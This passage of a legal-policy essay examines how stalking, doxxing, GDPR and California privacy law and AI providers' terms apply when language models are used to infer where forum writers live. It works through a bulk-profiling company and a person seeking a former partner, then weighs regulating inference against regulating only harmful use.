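Stalking laws apply regardless of how the offender found the victim. The American federal offence covers people who use the internet, among other means, in a course of conduct intended to harass, intimidate or injure someone. The conduct must also put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or be likely to cause substantial emotional distress. Inferring which city someone lives in does not meet this definition by itself.

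Doxxing means publishing someone's identifying details without their consent, usually to expose them to harassment. California makes it a crime to post such details with the intent to make someone fear for their safety and to get others to harass them. Illinois has allowed victims to sue since 2024. These laws can apply to an inferred address, but usually only after someone has published it.

A Dutch law that took effect in January 2024 covers obtaining identifying personal data, as well as spreading it, if the purpose is to frighten someone or cause them serious trouble. A person who searched for an address with that purpose could therefore commit an offence without publishing anything, although prosecutors would have to prove the purpose.

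### What AI companies and platforms forbid

Most large model providers forbid some kinds of profiling. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, bar customers from profiling or monitoring people, or gathering their private information, without authorisation. Google's policy bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models are more explicit, because they forbid *inferring* private information about people without the rights and consents the law requires. But Meta can't see what someone does with a model on their own computer.

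Social platforms' rules focus on how data is collected. Reddit and X both forbid scraping without permission. X also restricts developers from inferring sensitive traits such as health, ethnic origin and political affiliation, but its list doesn't include home city. These terms may not apply to everyone who can read the posts. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out.

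Platforms may also be responsible under the GDPR for what users post about each other. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice held an online marketplace responsible for personal data in an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. According to EU Law Analysis (2025), organising and making money from users' content can be enough to make a platform responsible, but the ruling relied on the data being sensitive. A forum might therefore not have the same duties when a user posts a critic's home city.

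The public sees only part of how companies enforce their rules. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on software for monitoring social media posts about protests. Such reports describe selected cases, so they don't show how much profiling goes undetected. Reddit's June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic over alleged scraping was about using posts to train models, not to locate users. Models sometimes refuse to guess where a writer lives, but not consistently enough to serve as enforcement.

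### A company that profiles a million forum users

Suppose a company scrapes the posts of a million forum users, has a language model guess where each one lives, and sells the list. Staab and colleagues paid four cents a profile, so at that rate the guesses would cost about $40,000. In their study, GPT-4 was right about 86% of the writers who had left usable clues, but only about 45% of the sample had left any. If both figures held for this forum, and the model also guessed a location for everyone else but was always wrong, about 385,000 locations would be right and 615,000 wrong.

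The GDPR would apply to users in the EU even if the company were based in the United States, because it covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU. The list contains usernames, so even its wrong entries are very likely personal data.

The company would probably claim a legitimate interest. Making money can count as one, but the company would also have to show that it needs a location for each person. If its customers only want to know which cities to advertise in, it could sell them totals for each city instead. The balance of interests is also against the company, because people who complain about traffic don't expect a company to sell their probable home city, and a stalker might buy the list. A regulator could reasonably reject the claim on either ground. The company would have a stronger argument if the governments' draft on AI became law.

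The company would also have to inform the users. Even if it had no email addresses for them, as in the EDPB's example of old posts, it could probably contact active users on a forum that allows private messages, so a notice on its own website might not be enough.

In December 2024, the French data protection authority fined Kaspr, a similar business, €240,000 for collecting contact details from LinkedIn, including those of people who had restricted who could see them. People had entered those details in their profiles themselves, so the case is only a partial precedent for locations guessed from someone's writing.

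In California, a company that gets at least half its revenue from selling personal information falls under the state's privacy law whatever its size. It may also have to register as a data broker, and since August 2026 registered brokers have had to process deletion requests that residents submit through a single state website. These rules apply only if the list contains personal information, and the company would say it doesn't because every guess came from public posts.

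The company would almost certainly break the forum's terms as well, and probably the model provider's.

### One person who looks for a former partner

Suppose someone pastes a former partner's posts into a chatbot and asks where that partner lives. American state privacy laws mostly regulate businesses, so they don't apply to the person asking. The GDPR exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity".

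The Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In 2003 it held that a Swedish woman who had published details about fellow church volunteers on a website was not exempt, and in 2014 it held the same for a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Reading someone's public posts at home and telling nobody is closer to a private activity than either of these. A court might still decide that systematically tracking a person who has fled isn't "purely personal", but the victim couldn't rely on that.

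The law's treatment of former partners is therefore uneven. The EDPB lists partners and friends among the people who might identify somebody in supposedly anonymous data, and warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. A researcher who publishes a file of forum posts may have to consider what a former partner could work out from it, even though the former partner who does so may be exempt.

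Under criminal law, guessing where a writer lives is probably legal in most places. Stalking laws are likely to apply if the searcher then repeatedly waits outside the victim's workplace, and a single visit may be an offence if a court has already ordered them to stay away. The chatbot's record of the request could help to prove intent, but only after the searcher has found the victim.

### Whether to regulate inference or only harmful use

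The main argument for regulating inference is that laws against harmful use come too late. Someone who has moved to escape a violent partner can't make a new address secret again once the partner knows it. Victims also can't complain about a guess they never hear of, and a stored list of guesses is dangerous even if its maker means no harm, because it could leak or be passed to someone else. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report on inferring locations from photographs, warns that the practice may discourage people from speaking and assembling freely, and that companies could make money from inferred locations.

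Supporters of regulating only harmful use point out that readers make inferences all the time. Anyone from Melbourne who reads the hook-turn comment will guess where its author lives. A law against such guesses would be impossible to enforce, and it could hinder dialect research, rescue work and writers who want to check their own drafts. In the United States it would also face a constitutional challenge, since the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is generally protected speech. Some critics find even the GDPR too broad, though it doesn't ban inference outright. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have interpreted it into a "law of everything".

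The case for regulating location inference is strong when a business does it in bulk and keeps the results. The business sells its guesses and keeps accounts, so a regulator can inspect the list and order its deletion. Requiring a legal basis for such a list doesn't stop anyone from reading a forum.

It is much weaker when someone asks a chatbot a single question, because the former partner's request may look exactly like one from a writer checking a draft. Laws against stalking and doxxing suit that case better. The Dutch approach, which also covers the search itself if it is meant to frighten someone, would let police act sooner. They would still have to learn about the search, which is unlikely if the person ran the model on their own computer.
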